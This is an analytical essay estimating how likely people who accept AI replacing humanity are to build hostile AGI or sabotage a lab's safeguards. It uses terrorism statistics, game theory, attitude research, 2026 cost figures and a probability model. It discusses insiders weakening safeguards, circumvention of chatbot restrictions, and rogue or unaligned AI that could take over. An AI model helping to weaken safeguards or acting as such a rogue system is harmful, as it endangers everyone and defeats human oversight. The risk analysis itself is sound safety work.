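The British figures come from *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2014). In July 2005, after suicide bombers attacked London, the polling company ICM asked 500 British Muslims whether further attacks of that kind would be justified. Five per cent said yes, which suggests that roughly 50,000 of Britain's million or so adult Muslims held that opinion. The police had made several hundred terrorism-related arrests since September 2001, or about one for every hundred of those people.

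In Pew Research Center surveys in 2007 and 2011, 8% of Muslims in the United States said that suicide bombing and similar violence against civilians was often or sometimes justified in defence of Islam. This suggests that about 80,000 people held this view, compared with hundreds of arrests. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

That 1% is a rough figure. Five per cent of the British sample was only 25 people, so sampling error alone could put the true number of believers anywhere from about 30,000 to 70,000. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because the police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones. Some of those arrested joined without holding the opinion first. The arrests also took place over about twelve years, so the annual rate was closer to one in a thousand.

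It is still the only rate here with actual counts for both the numerator and the denominator, and it applies to people who had told a pollster that killing civilians could be justified. People who sympathise with a cause but reject violence should act violently less often.

### Who would destroy humanity if they could

Researchers who study the danger from such people have mostly asked about motives, because they have few cases to count. Torres imagines a world in which everyone has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. A person who wanted extinction would have to want everyone else dead and not mind dying too. That excludes most governments and political terrorists, who want to change the world and need people left in it.

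Torres lists five kinds of agent that might cause extinction or permanently cripple civilisation:

- a superintelligence
- people with private motives, such as a grudge against society
- radical environmentalists
- religious terrorists
- rogue states

Torres thinks people with private motives could be the most numerous. The study has no category for someone who wants to replace humanity with something better. It mentions programmers who might make a superintelligence hostile on purpose, but doesn't discuss why they would.

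*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) includes a second typology, more useful here, that sorts people by their goals: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war or other global violence, and causing human extinction. Aum belongs under apocalyptic war and efilists under extinction. Someone who built an AI to wipe people out would also belong under extinction, even if they expected the AI to be wonderful.

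Torres also thinks that Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. That may be true, but it is weak evidence of who would start a project to build hostile AGI, because the work would take years, in which an engineer could lose heart, run out of money or tell someone who objects.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity. But one person would find this much harder than a group would, and the group's members would have to share the motive. They see three kinds of ideology that might give a group that motive. The first holds that the world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, as Aum believed. The second holds that nature would be better off without people. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, which could make painlessly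 ending all life seem kind.

In 2023 they had not yet seen anyone outside a government adopt negative utilitarianism as a platform. Bartkus did so in 2025, citing it as one of his philosophies. A motive that had looked purely academic thus produced an attacker within two years, though not one who could threaten humanity.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also point out that a terrorist could ignore alignment research and build an unaligned superintelligence, or that a radicalised computer scientist could build one with an employer's data centre. They put the immediate risk at zero because nobody had built a superintelligence. They think sabotage would be easier, since a small group, or even one person, wouldn't need unusual skills to remove the safeguards around someone else's superintelligence, though a catastrophe would then depend on circumstances outside the saboteur's control. Such sabotage is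 on the fifth rung of the ladder of acts, weakening safeguards on purpose. Overall, they judge it extremely unlikely that terrorists will destroy humanity in the near or medium term.

### Attacks on the AI industry

People have committed violence over AI, but not because they wanted it to replace humanity. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and someone else shot at the home of an Indianapolis politician who had backed a data centre. In her interview with Qureshi, Jasmine Sun connects such violence with public anger at the industry. She argues that most office workers today can't object to automation the way twentieth-century factory workers could, by bargaining through their unions.

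Investigators say the man accused of attacking Altman's house had warned online that the race to build AI would probably end in human extinction. If they are right, he feared the outcome that successionists accept. Neither attack should count as a case of someone acting on a wish for extinction.

### Whether the 1% applies to successionists

There are good reasons to expect a lower rate among successionists. Sutton, Verdon and Faggella have not called for violence, so they would rank below the people on whom McCauley and Moskalenko based their 1% figure. Public activity such as organising a symposium on the worthy successor also doesn't show that someone is moving toward violence or sabotage. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) reviews studies of what people say they would do for a cause, and these support treating legal activism and illegal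 action as separate tendencies.

Successionists in the AI industry also have careers. In a study of jihadists in Canada and four European countries, summarised by McCauley and Moskalenko, Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists with 28 radicals who had not turned to violence. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have gone to university and to have had a job. The sample is small, and many terrorists in the 1970s came from comfortable homes, so a good salary doesn't rule out violence. Still, this limited evidence suggests that successionists with careers are more like the non-violent radicals than the terrorists.

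AI successionists also want something to come after humanity. In the Truthdig essay, Torres distinguishes them from efilists, who want humanity to die out and leave no successors, which successionists would consider a tragedy. An efilist loses nothing if an attack goes wrong, as long as it kills people, but a botched AGI could leave most successionists without the worthy successor they want.

The practical difference between setting off a bomb and building AGI is even larger. Bartkus was researching explosives by late January 2025 and set off his bomb less than four months later, with a car, a garage and apparently one helper. Building AGI would take a great deal of money and skilled staff.

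The 1% could be too low for employees of a leading lab, though, because they already have some of the means to act. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few radicals act. Their example is Humam al-Balawi, who wrote furious jihadist posts for months but did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He later killed himself and others by bombing a CIA base in Afghanistan. Most British Muslims who told ICM that attacks were justified had no bomb and didn't know how to make one, whereas a successionist on a lab's safety team already has access to the safeguards.

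Strong emotion might matter too. Some lone attackers are what McCauley and Moskalenko call "caring-compelled": sociable, apparently normal people who feel others' suffering unusually strongly and think they personally must stop it. Clayton Waagner, who twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, decided to act while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. Most successionists care about minds that don't exist yet, and this concern is unlikely to stir such strong emotion. But an engineer who became convinced that a lab was tormenting conscious AIs might feel much as Waagner did.

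In Truthdig, Torres calls Silicon Valley's supporters of extinction a far greater threat than lone attackers like Bartkus, because they have the power to shape the future. They may be able to do far more harm, but we can't infer from their power what share of them would do it on purpose. Even a tiny share would matter a great deal. If a hundred successionists had the access to sabotage a leading lab, and each independently had a 1% chance of trying, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. At 0.01% each, the chance would be about 1%. Successionists differ from the comparison groups in belief and circumstances, which suggests that the true figure is well below 1%, but no group is similar enough for us to estimate how far below.

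## Explanations of the gap and how to tell them apart

As far as anyone knows, none of today's successionists has started a project to build hostile AI. There are at least five possible reasons. They may not mean what they say. They may want only a worthy successor, which nobody knows how to make. They may expect ordinary AI development to replace humanity without their help. They may not have the money. Or conscience, the law, their employers or fear of disgrace may hold them back.

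Several of these explanations could be true of the same person, but it matters which one is decisive. Someone who lacks only the money could become dangerous if building hostile AI gets cheap, while someone who was just showing off probably won't.

### Whether it is cheap talk

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines its subject as messages that are free to send, don't commit the speaker to anything and can't be verified. This is narrower than the everyday saying that talk is cheap, which usually means that it is easier to say something than to do it. The classic model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

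Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin imagine a company with a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

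Sobel and Crawford show that when the interests of speaker and listener partly conflict, the speaker can convey only a rough category. Suppose successionists' commitment is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each wants listeners to think they are 0.1 more committed than they are. Listeners can't trust an exact figure, because everyone would inflate theirs. They can trust a choice between "mild" and "strong" if the dividing line is at 0.3. They then take "mild" to mean 0.15, the average of that group, and "strong" to mean 0.65. A speaker at exactly 0.3 wants listeners to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both, so speakers below 0.3 prefer "mild", those above it prefer "strong", and nobody gains by choosing the wrong word.

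Listeners learn something from this, but "strong" covers everyone from the lukewarm to the fanatical. If speakers wanted to seem 0.25 more committed than they are, listeners could learn nothing from what they said.

Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for statements about a speaker's plans. A statement is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants people to believe it only when it is true. It is "self-committing" if being believed gives the speaker a reason to go through with it. "I'm off to the Italian place" passes both tests when Susan says it to a friend who wants to eat with her. "I'm going to build the machine that replaces us" fails both. A founder who craves attention would want people to believe it even if it were false, while someone who really planned it would be wise to keep quiet. People who believed it would probably try to stop the speaker, which gives the speaker less reason to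 go ahead.

Successionists rarely announce any such plan, though. They express an opinion that most people find repellent. Someone who tells a newspaper that human extinction might be acceptable can lose friends, customers and job offers, so this isn't cheap talk in the game theorists' sense. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between cheap talk, where people can lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but can't lie. That model is about what speakers lose by lying, whereas voicing a taboo view hurts honest and dishonest speakers alike.

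Publicly endorsing AI replacing humanity can separate believers from pretenders if believers gain more from speaking. Suppose that anyone who voices the view loses goodwill worth $10,000. A believer values candour and new allies at $15,000, while someone who doesn't hold the view would get only $2,000 worth of attention, so only the believer will speak. Public endorsement is therefore evidence of belief, but not of intent to build hostile AI, because a believer with no such plan gains just as much from speaking. It may even be slight evidence against a secret plan, because a believer who has one loses more by drawing attention to himself.

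This reasoning doesn't work for people who enjoy causing outrage, because the taboo attracts them. It also works badly for private remarks. Someone talking over drinks among sympathisers may be more candid than in an interview, but also risks less by making things up.

The best evidence for the cheap talk explanation is that so much successionist talk is jokes and party conversation. But the explanation doesn't fit someone like Sutton very well, because he has defended his view under his own name, to unsympathetic audiences, for more than a decade.

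### What attitudes say about behaviour

Even sincere opinions can be a poor guide to behaviour. The most famous demonstration is Richard LaPiere's 1934 study. Armitage and Christian (2003), in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, recount how he toured the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling. Only one of the roughly 250 hotels, restaurants and other businesses they visited refused to serve them. When LaPiere later wrote to ask the owners whether they would accept Chinese guests, 118 of the 128 who replied said no.

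In *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, Frymier and Nadler (2017) point out obvious flaws in LaPiere's study. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple, and a white man was with the couple. In *Attitudes versus actions*, Dockery and Bedeian (1989) suggest that readers have commonly misunderstood LaPiere. They define a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so in their view he found a gap between people's true attitudes and their questionnaire answers.

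The owners sounded more hostile when they answered an abstract question than they were when a couple stood in front of them. Serving the couple was also easier, because refusing would have meant a scene. A successionist who tells an interviewer that humanity is dispensable is also answering an abstract question, and doing nothing is easier for him than acting on his answer.

In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies of attitudes and behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.15, which means that differences in attitude accounted for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Individual correlations rarely exceeded 0.30. According to Frymier and Nadler, critics objected that Wicker had relied mainly on laboratory experiments, and that studies of real life, such as voting, found a closer connection. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) later reported an average correlation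 of 0.38 across 88 studies, or about 14% of the variation.

A lot depends on what the researchers ask. In a study published in 1979, Davidson and Jaccard asked 244 women about birth control and checked two years later who had used the pill. Frymier and Nadler give the correlations:

| Attitude the women reported | Correlation with using the pill over two years |
|---|---|
| Toward birth control | 0.08 |
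| Toward birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Toward using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Toward using them in the next two years | 0.57 |

Interviewers have mostly asked successionists about AI replacing humanity in general. A much better question would be "If someone gave you the money, would you spend the next two years building an AI to replace people?" We would learn more from an honest no than from general remarks about humanity's future, although someone who meant yes might well lie.

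Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, combined experiments on newly formed attitudes in 4,598 people. An attitude predicted behaviour better if people expressed it often, felt confident about it, had heard only one side of the argument or had direct experience of its object. Successionists who argue publicly for their view repeat it often, and many seem confident of it, which should make it a better guide to what they do. But nobody has direct experience of a superior successor. Attitudes that people report in public may also be a poor guide to what they do in private, including secret sabotage.

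The difficulty of a behaviour probably also affects how well attitudes predict it. In *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005) put the correlation between attitudes and behaviour at 0.30 when the behaviour was unusually difficult and people felt unusually strong pressure to perform it. However, *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, an analysis of five surveys on environmental behaviour, found an average correlation of 0.54. The correlation was lower for extremely easy and extremely difficult acts, but this was probably due to the methods used to measure it.

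The correlation is also a poor guide to rare acts because it can be close to zero even when only believers act. Suppose half of 2,000 people think AI should replace humanity, and one of those believers tries to bring this about while nobody else does. The correlation between belief and action is then only about 0.02. A low correlation shows that most believers do nothing, which is reassuring about any given believer, but it doesn't rule out that one will act.

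### From intention to action

An intention is closer to action than an attitude is, because it is a decision to do something. Still, *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that people carry out only about half of their intentions. Across 422 studies, intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.53. But when experimenters changed people's intentions by a medium to large amount, behaviour changed by only about a third of a standard deviation. Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and don't, rather than from people who act without intending to.

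We can't apply that half to successionists. Most haven't said they intend to build anything, and much of this research is about things like exercising or taking medicine, which people can usually do alone and quickly. Sheeran and Webb note that people are more likely to do what they intend when it is easy, and that they often fail at the preparations. Buying condoms is a single preparatory step, but an AGI project would have thousands, many of which would need other people's help.

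Two other findings bear more directly on successionists. People become less likely to carry out an intention that is part of their identity once others take notice of it, apparently because they already feel like the sort of person they wanted to be. A successionist who is praised for his views at a symposium may therefore feel that he has done enough. But people who feel a moral obligation to act are more likely to follow through, which makes the fourth grade of endorsement, a duty to bring replacement about, more worrying than a mere preference.

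*Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (2022) adds that strong intentions last longer, are harder to change and are more likely to bias how people process information about the act. A successionist determined to build an AI might therefore persuade himself that it was worthy when a neutral observer would have doubts.

### Waiting for a worthy successor

If nobody can reliably give an AI particular values, people who would accept only a worthy successor have nothing to build yet. An advantage of this explanation is that it assumes they mean what they say. It also fits Faggella's behavior, since he holds discussions and hasn't announced an AI.

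The objection is that a worthiness condition can be too weak to restrain anyone. The young Yudkowsky expected any superintelligence to be good, and the lab researcher in New York would apparently have been satisfied with anything trained on human text. If concern about worthiness holds successionists back, they should care about alignment and whether machines can be conscious, and some should be spending money or time on those problems. A successionist who shows no interest in either probably has some other reason for not building hostile AI.

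### Leaving it to the AI companies

A successionist may also see no need to act, because the AI companies will replace humanity in the normal course of business. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who argue that a technological revolution is coming anyway and that people can only speed it up or leave others to begin it. A successionist could easily adopt this reasoning, although the essay is not about getting rid of people. Companies with billions of dollars are already racing to build AGI, so one more small laboratory would hardly change when it arrives.

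The leading AI companies say they want their AI to serve people. If they succeed, humanity stays in charge, so a successionist who is waiting for these companies to build humanity's replacement has to assume either that alignment will fail or that people will eventually choose to hand over power. If he thinks safety measures are the main obstacle, he has more reason to campaign against them than to found a rival company. And if he cares what kind of AI takes over, he won't be satisfied with just any AI.

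### Kulveit's account of why the view appeals

Kulveit thinks successionism appeals to AI workers because it eases the strain of building something they know could be disastrous. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he traces this "builder's dilemma" to their wish to think of themselves as good. He lists four other sources of tension: sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side, and the clash between the risks and a lifelong belief that progress is good.

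Kulveit argues that ideas which relieve this tension tend to spread whether or not they are true. The ideal one would let AI workers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism can support all three beliefs because it treats the worst outcome as an achievement. He considers it one of the less common remedies. Other remedies include "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" and the belief that the risk isn't very high.

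If he is right, it is not surprising that successionists so rarely act on their view. A researcher who adopts it to feel better about his job doesn't need to do anything new. The view might make him careless, but it wouldn't lead him to build hostile AI on purpose.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he has overlapping concerns about ideas of AI doom and has notes for an essay on them. He said that readers get confused when he explains the theory without a case study, and that any particular example would have been controversial, though he accepted that he could have used several. One reader thought many successionists had simply reasoned their way to the view. Kulveit answered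 that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of it he describes.

Ngo is right that none of this refutes successionism, since a comforting belief can be true. Kulveit's account is still useful for asking whether the view leads people to build hostile AI, because that question doesn't depend on whether the view is true. The account's main weakness is that Kulveit offers no data. It also fits some people badly. Yudkowsky wanted to create a superintelligence before he had any AI work to feel guilty about, and Faggella is a market researcher. Interviewers could test the account by asking lab employees whether they adopted the view before or after taking the job, and by asking again after they leave.

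### Money and other restraints

The simplest explanation is that building AGI costs too much. The leading companies have spent billions of dollars on it, and only a handful of successionists could raise anything comparable. Investors would also question whether they could benefit from their returns once AI had replaced humanity.

Cost can't be the whole explanation, because people often start projects they can't afford to finish. Yudkowsky's institute set out to build a superintelligence with one couple's money, and the programmer behind NDEYSS, the plan for a race of digital beings, had no known funding. A hostile equivalent would need little more than a free GitHub account. The surveys of AGI projects found none, though they could easily have missed one. A sensible person might not bother with a hopeless attempt, but that would be partly because it would achieve nothing, not just because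 he couldn't pay for it.

Sabotage is a better test of whether a lack of money is all that stops successionists, because one on a lab's safety team wouldn't need to buy any hardware. If money were the only obstacle, some of them should already be weakening safeguards on purpose. Nobody has publicly identified a case, but a careful saboteur would be hard to catch, so this is only moderate evidence that something else holds them back.

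One possible explanation is conscience. Someone can believe in theory that humanity should make way for better minds and still be unable to do anything that would kill their neighbours, much as LaPiere's hotel owners couldn't bring themselves to turn away a polite couple. Another is that other people could stop them. In a lab, colleagues may review their code, and their employer can fire them or call the police. Outside a lab, a founder who admitted to wanting to build hostile AI would find it hard to hire anyone.

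These restraints have limits. Conscience may motivate someone who sincerely feels a duty to end the human era. Fear of disgrace may lead people to hide what they are doing instead of stopping, and an outsider often can't tell which they have done.

### A rule for when to act

We can compare these explanations by writing the successionist's choice as a rule. He should act only if

Δ*p* × *V* > *C* + *R*

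where Δ*p* is the change his own project makes to the chance of succession, *V* is the value he puts on succession, *C* is the money cost and *R* is the personal risk. To put everything in dollars, let *V* be the most he would personally give up to turn no chance of succession into a certainty. Someone who talks about the destiny of the universe but wouldn't give up a year's salary for it has a low *V*.

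Suppose a very rich successionist would give up $1 billion to guarantee succession. A project that raises the chance of succession by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million, to him. The project would cost $1 billion. He also sees a 10% chance of a prosecution that he would pay $2 million to avoid, which adds an expected cost of $200,000. The total expected cost is just over $1 billion, far more than the project is worth to him, so he does nothing.

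If the money cost falls a thousandfold, to $1 million, the total becomes $1.2 million and he goes ahead. The *V* above which someone would act drops from about $100 billion to $120 million.

The other explanations give different results at the same low price:

- **Cheap talk.** If he would really give up only $1 million for succession, the project is worth $10,000 to him and he stays at home.
- **Succession is coming anyway.** If his project would raise the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it is worth $100,000, which is still too little.
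- **Personal restraints.** If he would pay $20 million to avoid the guilt, disgrace and legal danger, the total is $21 million, which is more than the $10 million he stands to gain.

For the person who wants a worthy successor, *V* depends on whether the AI he builds is worthy. Suppose a worthy successor is worth $1 billion to him, and an unworthy one is as bad as losing $2 billion. If he thinks his AI has a 60% chance of being worthy, *V* is 0.6 × $1 billion − 0.4 × $2 billion, or −$200 million, and he wouldn't build it even if it were free. *V* is positive only if the chance is more than two in three. At 90%, *V* is $700 million and the project is worth $7 million, so he builds it at the lower price. He is therefore waiting for progress in alignment at least as much as for cheaper chips, and a breakthrough that made AI safer in most people's hands could persuade him to build hostile AI.

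If building becomes cheap, Δ*p* could also fall, because the very rich successionist's project matters less when many other people can do the same. If his project raises the chance of succession by only a tenth of a percentage point, he values it at $1 million, which is less than the $1.2 million cost.

The rule is a simplification. For many people conscience is an absolute prohibition that no sum of money would outweigh. Someone who thinks the whole future of the universe is at stake might put no limit on *V*, and under the rule he should then act on even the slimmest chance, though very few people live that way. The rule also gives only a necessary condition for acting, and some people who meet it will still procrastinate, lose interest or fail to find a co-founder.

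As long as building AGI costs billions, all five explanations predict that almost nobody will try to build hostile AI, so we can't use the lack of known projects to work out which is right. They make different predictions about what would happen if the cost fell a lot. The predictions below assume nothing else changes, including how well people can align AI.

| Explanation | Term in the rule | If the money cost falls a thousandfold | What would count against it |
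|---|---|---|---|
| The talk is cheap | *V* is close to zero | Talk continues and almost nobody builds | Speakers give up money, jobs or safety for a project |
| Only a worthy successor will do | *V* is negative until worthiness is likely | Little building at first, and more interest in alignment and machine consciousness | Believers build without checking what the AI values |
| Ordinary development will get there anyway | Δ*p* is close to zero | Few separate projects, while believers wait or join existing companies | Believers start their own projects although the big companies are advancing quickly |
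| Building is too expensive | *C* is too high | Serious projects appear soon after the price falls | Believers who can easily afford it still don't build |
| Conscience, law, employers or stigma hold people back | *R* is too high, or conscience forbids the act | Little change, unless people can also build in secret or enforcement weakens | Believers build openly despite the penalties |

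## What would change if building AGI became cheap

We can't tell the five explanations apart until building AGI gets much cheaper, so it would help to know how soon that might happen. That depends largely on what a deliberate builder has to pay for. They could train a new model from scratch, modify an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), or give a destructive goal to an AI agent that already works, and these options differ greatly in cost.

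### What it costs in 2026

Training a leading model keeps getting more expensive. According to Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Epoch AI, the research group that published their estimate, reports in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total presumably includes the cost of serving customers,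 which someone who wanted to end the human era could avoid.

Denain and Wu also looked at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research and development computing over about a year. Final training took roughly 23% and 12% of this, or about $32 million and $27 million. Companies that follow the leaders pay less because they can skip some experiments by learning what works from publications, rumours or the leaders' own models. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves.

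A builder also needs research staff. An earlier Epoch AI study found that they accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the price of using AI at any fixed level of ability has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year, which is faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year. At these rates, a thousandfold fall, like the one in the successionist's decision rule, would take between about 2.7 and 4.3 years.

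Those figures don't apply to training, though. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year while the cost grows 3.5-fold, so a dollar buys about 40% more computation each year. At that rate, the cost of training a given model would take about 19 years to fall a thousandfold. Better algorithms would shorten that time, perhaps by a lot.

A builder who starts with an open-weight model can skip most of the training. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, explains that anyone can download and run the weights, and that the most permissive licences also let people modify and redistribute them. The price of modifying a model depends on how much further training the person wants. Denain and Wu assume that a suitable chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour to rent. At that rate, a hypothetical job using 64 chips for a week would cost about $16,000 to $32,000,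 plus wages for people with the skills to do it.

The open-weight models available for this are quite close to the best publicly available closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

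Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap between open models and the best publicly available ones, but the gap between open models and the best AI that exists is probably longer.

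Giving a goal to an existing agent costs almost nothing, as ChaosGPT's operator showed. The expense comes from running the agent long enough to make progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, worked from public security fixes for Firefox that hadn't reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. That work is skilled and dangerous, but it is still very far from destroying humanity.

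None of these models is an AGI, but the figures suggest that AGI could become cheap suddenly, and that one company's decision about whether to publish a model could affect the cost more than a decade of cheaper chips. Suppose a company builds the first AGI for $10 billion. Unless someone publishes a comparable model, everyone else has to wait for training to get cheaper, which could take many years. If someone releases an open-weight equivalent four months later, the cost of obtaining an AGI that can be modified immediately drops from billions of dollars to tens of thousands.

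### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the phrase "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world where any inventive science student could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and he thinks hundreds of people there would each destroy at least one city.

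His reasoning relies on the law of large numbers. If a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to do this, a large enough population will contain many who do. Some would act out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and others to extort money.

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. Civilisation might well survive, since most cities would probably escape. But if those five could instead make a germ that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. An AGI that could kill everyone is like the germ, so it would be a disaster if a small competent group could build one, even if doing so were well beyond the average hobbyist.

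All this assumes a world roughly like ours, where governments can't reliably stop individuals before they act, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom thinks it's an open question whether any technology will be this dangerous, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that none will.

The weak point is the assumption that each person has a "small but appreciable chance" of trying to cause such harm. Among eight billion people, a chance of one in ten million would mean about 800 people try, but at one in a hundred billion, probably nobody would. The assumption is easy to accept for destroying cities, because terrorists have already sought nuclear weapons. There is no such record of people trying to replace humanity with AI, so there could be nobody who would try it unless a very large number of people had the means.

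In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio applies similar reasoning to AI. He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so engineers can in principle build something as intelligent. A computer with human-level learning abilities would surpass people because it could copy itself, share what each copy learned and read far faster than anyone. If such a machine were unaligned and acted on its own, it could do catastrophic harm, and someone could build one as soon as the method was known.

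Under the heading "Genocidal Humans", Bengio argues that once the recipe for AGI exists, the fastest way to get a rogue AI is for someone with the skills and means to build one on purpose. He lists anger, hatred, sociopathy and psychosis among the possible causes. Such people are currently somewhat rare and generally lack the means to harm all of humanity, but a public recipe and cheap hardware would give them the means. An AI that understood ordinary language would make this easier still, because almost anyone could tell it what to do. Developers could try to make the AI refuse harmful requests, but Bengio notes that people got around ChatGPT's restrictions within a few months.

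Most of the motives on Bengio's list could also drive an ordinary mass murderer, and successionism isn't among them. If any competent hacker could run an AGI, successionists would probably be a minority of the people to worry about. Successionists matter more while AGI remains hard to build, because they are concentrated among people who know how to build AI.

### How many AI developers accept replacement

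A claim circulates online, usually without a source, that 5 to 10% of people in AI development would find it acceptable for AGI to replace humanity. It probably comes from the impression that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on extinction risk, formed in conversations with people in the field.

If so, it is a useful anecdote but a poor estimate. People who talk to Critch about extinction are not a random sample of AI developers, and someone who calmly accepts the end of humanity is easier to remember than someone who says he hasn't thought about it. Even if 7 people in a random sample of 100 accepted replacement, the share among all developers could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

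"Acceptable" is also vague enough to cover people who endorsed replacement to different degrees, as well as people who were arguing for the sake of it.

The other evidence is no stronger. Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many lab researchers, thinks such beliefs are uncommon in the labs. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion essay, warns that a large fraction of people in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way, and that some might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. But a utilitarian could just as easily conclude that extinction is too great a risk, since a botched AGI might leave nobody to be happy. The 5% figure could be about right for a loosely worded question, but the share who would still say yes after a careful explanation could easily be 1% or less.

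### The chance that at least one person tries

Suppose that *N* people can build an unaligned AGI, that a share *s* of them are successionists, and that a share *a* of those would act on the view. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tries is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *sa*)ᴺ

The table's inputs are illustrative. It sets *s* at 5%, the low end of the doubtful figure, and uses three values of *a*. The highest, 1%, is roughly the rate at which people who justified jihadist violence acted, and is probably too high for successionists.

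| People able to build (*N*) | *a* = 1% | *a* = 0.01% | *a* = 1 in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 39% | 1% |

As long as only 100 people can build AGI, *P* stays below 1% if fewer than about one successionist in 500 would act. If 100,000 people could build it, that rate would have to be below about one in 500,000. Nobody could establish such a low rate by studying successionists, because there are almost certainly far fewer than 500,000 of them.

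Because *s* and *a* are multiplied together, the same percentage error in either one changes *P* equally, but we know much less about *a*. The share of AI developers who accept replacement (*s*) might be anywhere from 1% to 10%, a tenfold range. The share of those who would act (*a*) might be anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred, a ten-thousandfold range. A better survey of developers' opinions therefore wouldn't narrow the estimate of *P* very much.

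The inputs can also change as AGI gets cheaper. The 5% figure is for people who work in AI. If 100,000 people could build AGI, many of them would come from outside the field and would probably be less sympathetic to the view. If *s* were 0.5%, the rate of action, *a*, would still have to be very low, below about one in 50,000. That rate may go up or down, because under the decision rule a lower price makes a project more attractive, but having many other builders makes it less useful.

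### Doubt about the rate of action

The table treats *a* as known, but our doubt about it applies to all successionists at once. If they are harmless, it is probably for reasons most of them share, such as conscience or a wish for a worthy successor, so an explanation that is wrong is likely to be wrong about many of them.

This can greatly lower the risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no successionist would ever act and a 10% chance that 1% of them would. The average value of *a* is then 0.1%. Putting that average into the formula for 100,000 people gives a 99% chance of an attempt, but the correct answer is about 10%, because somebody would almost certainly try in the second case and nobody would in the first.

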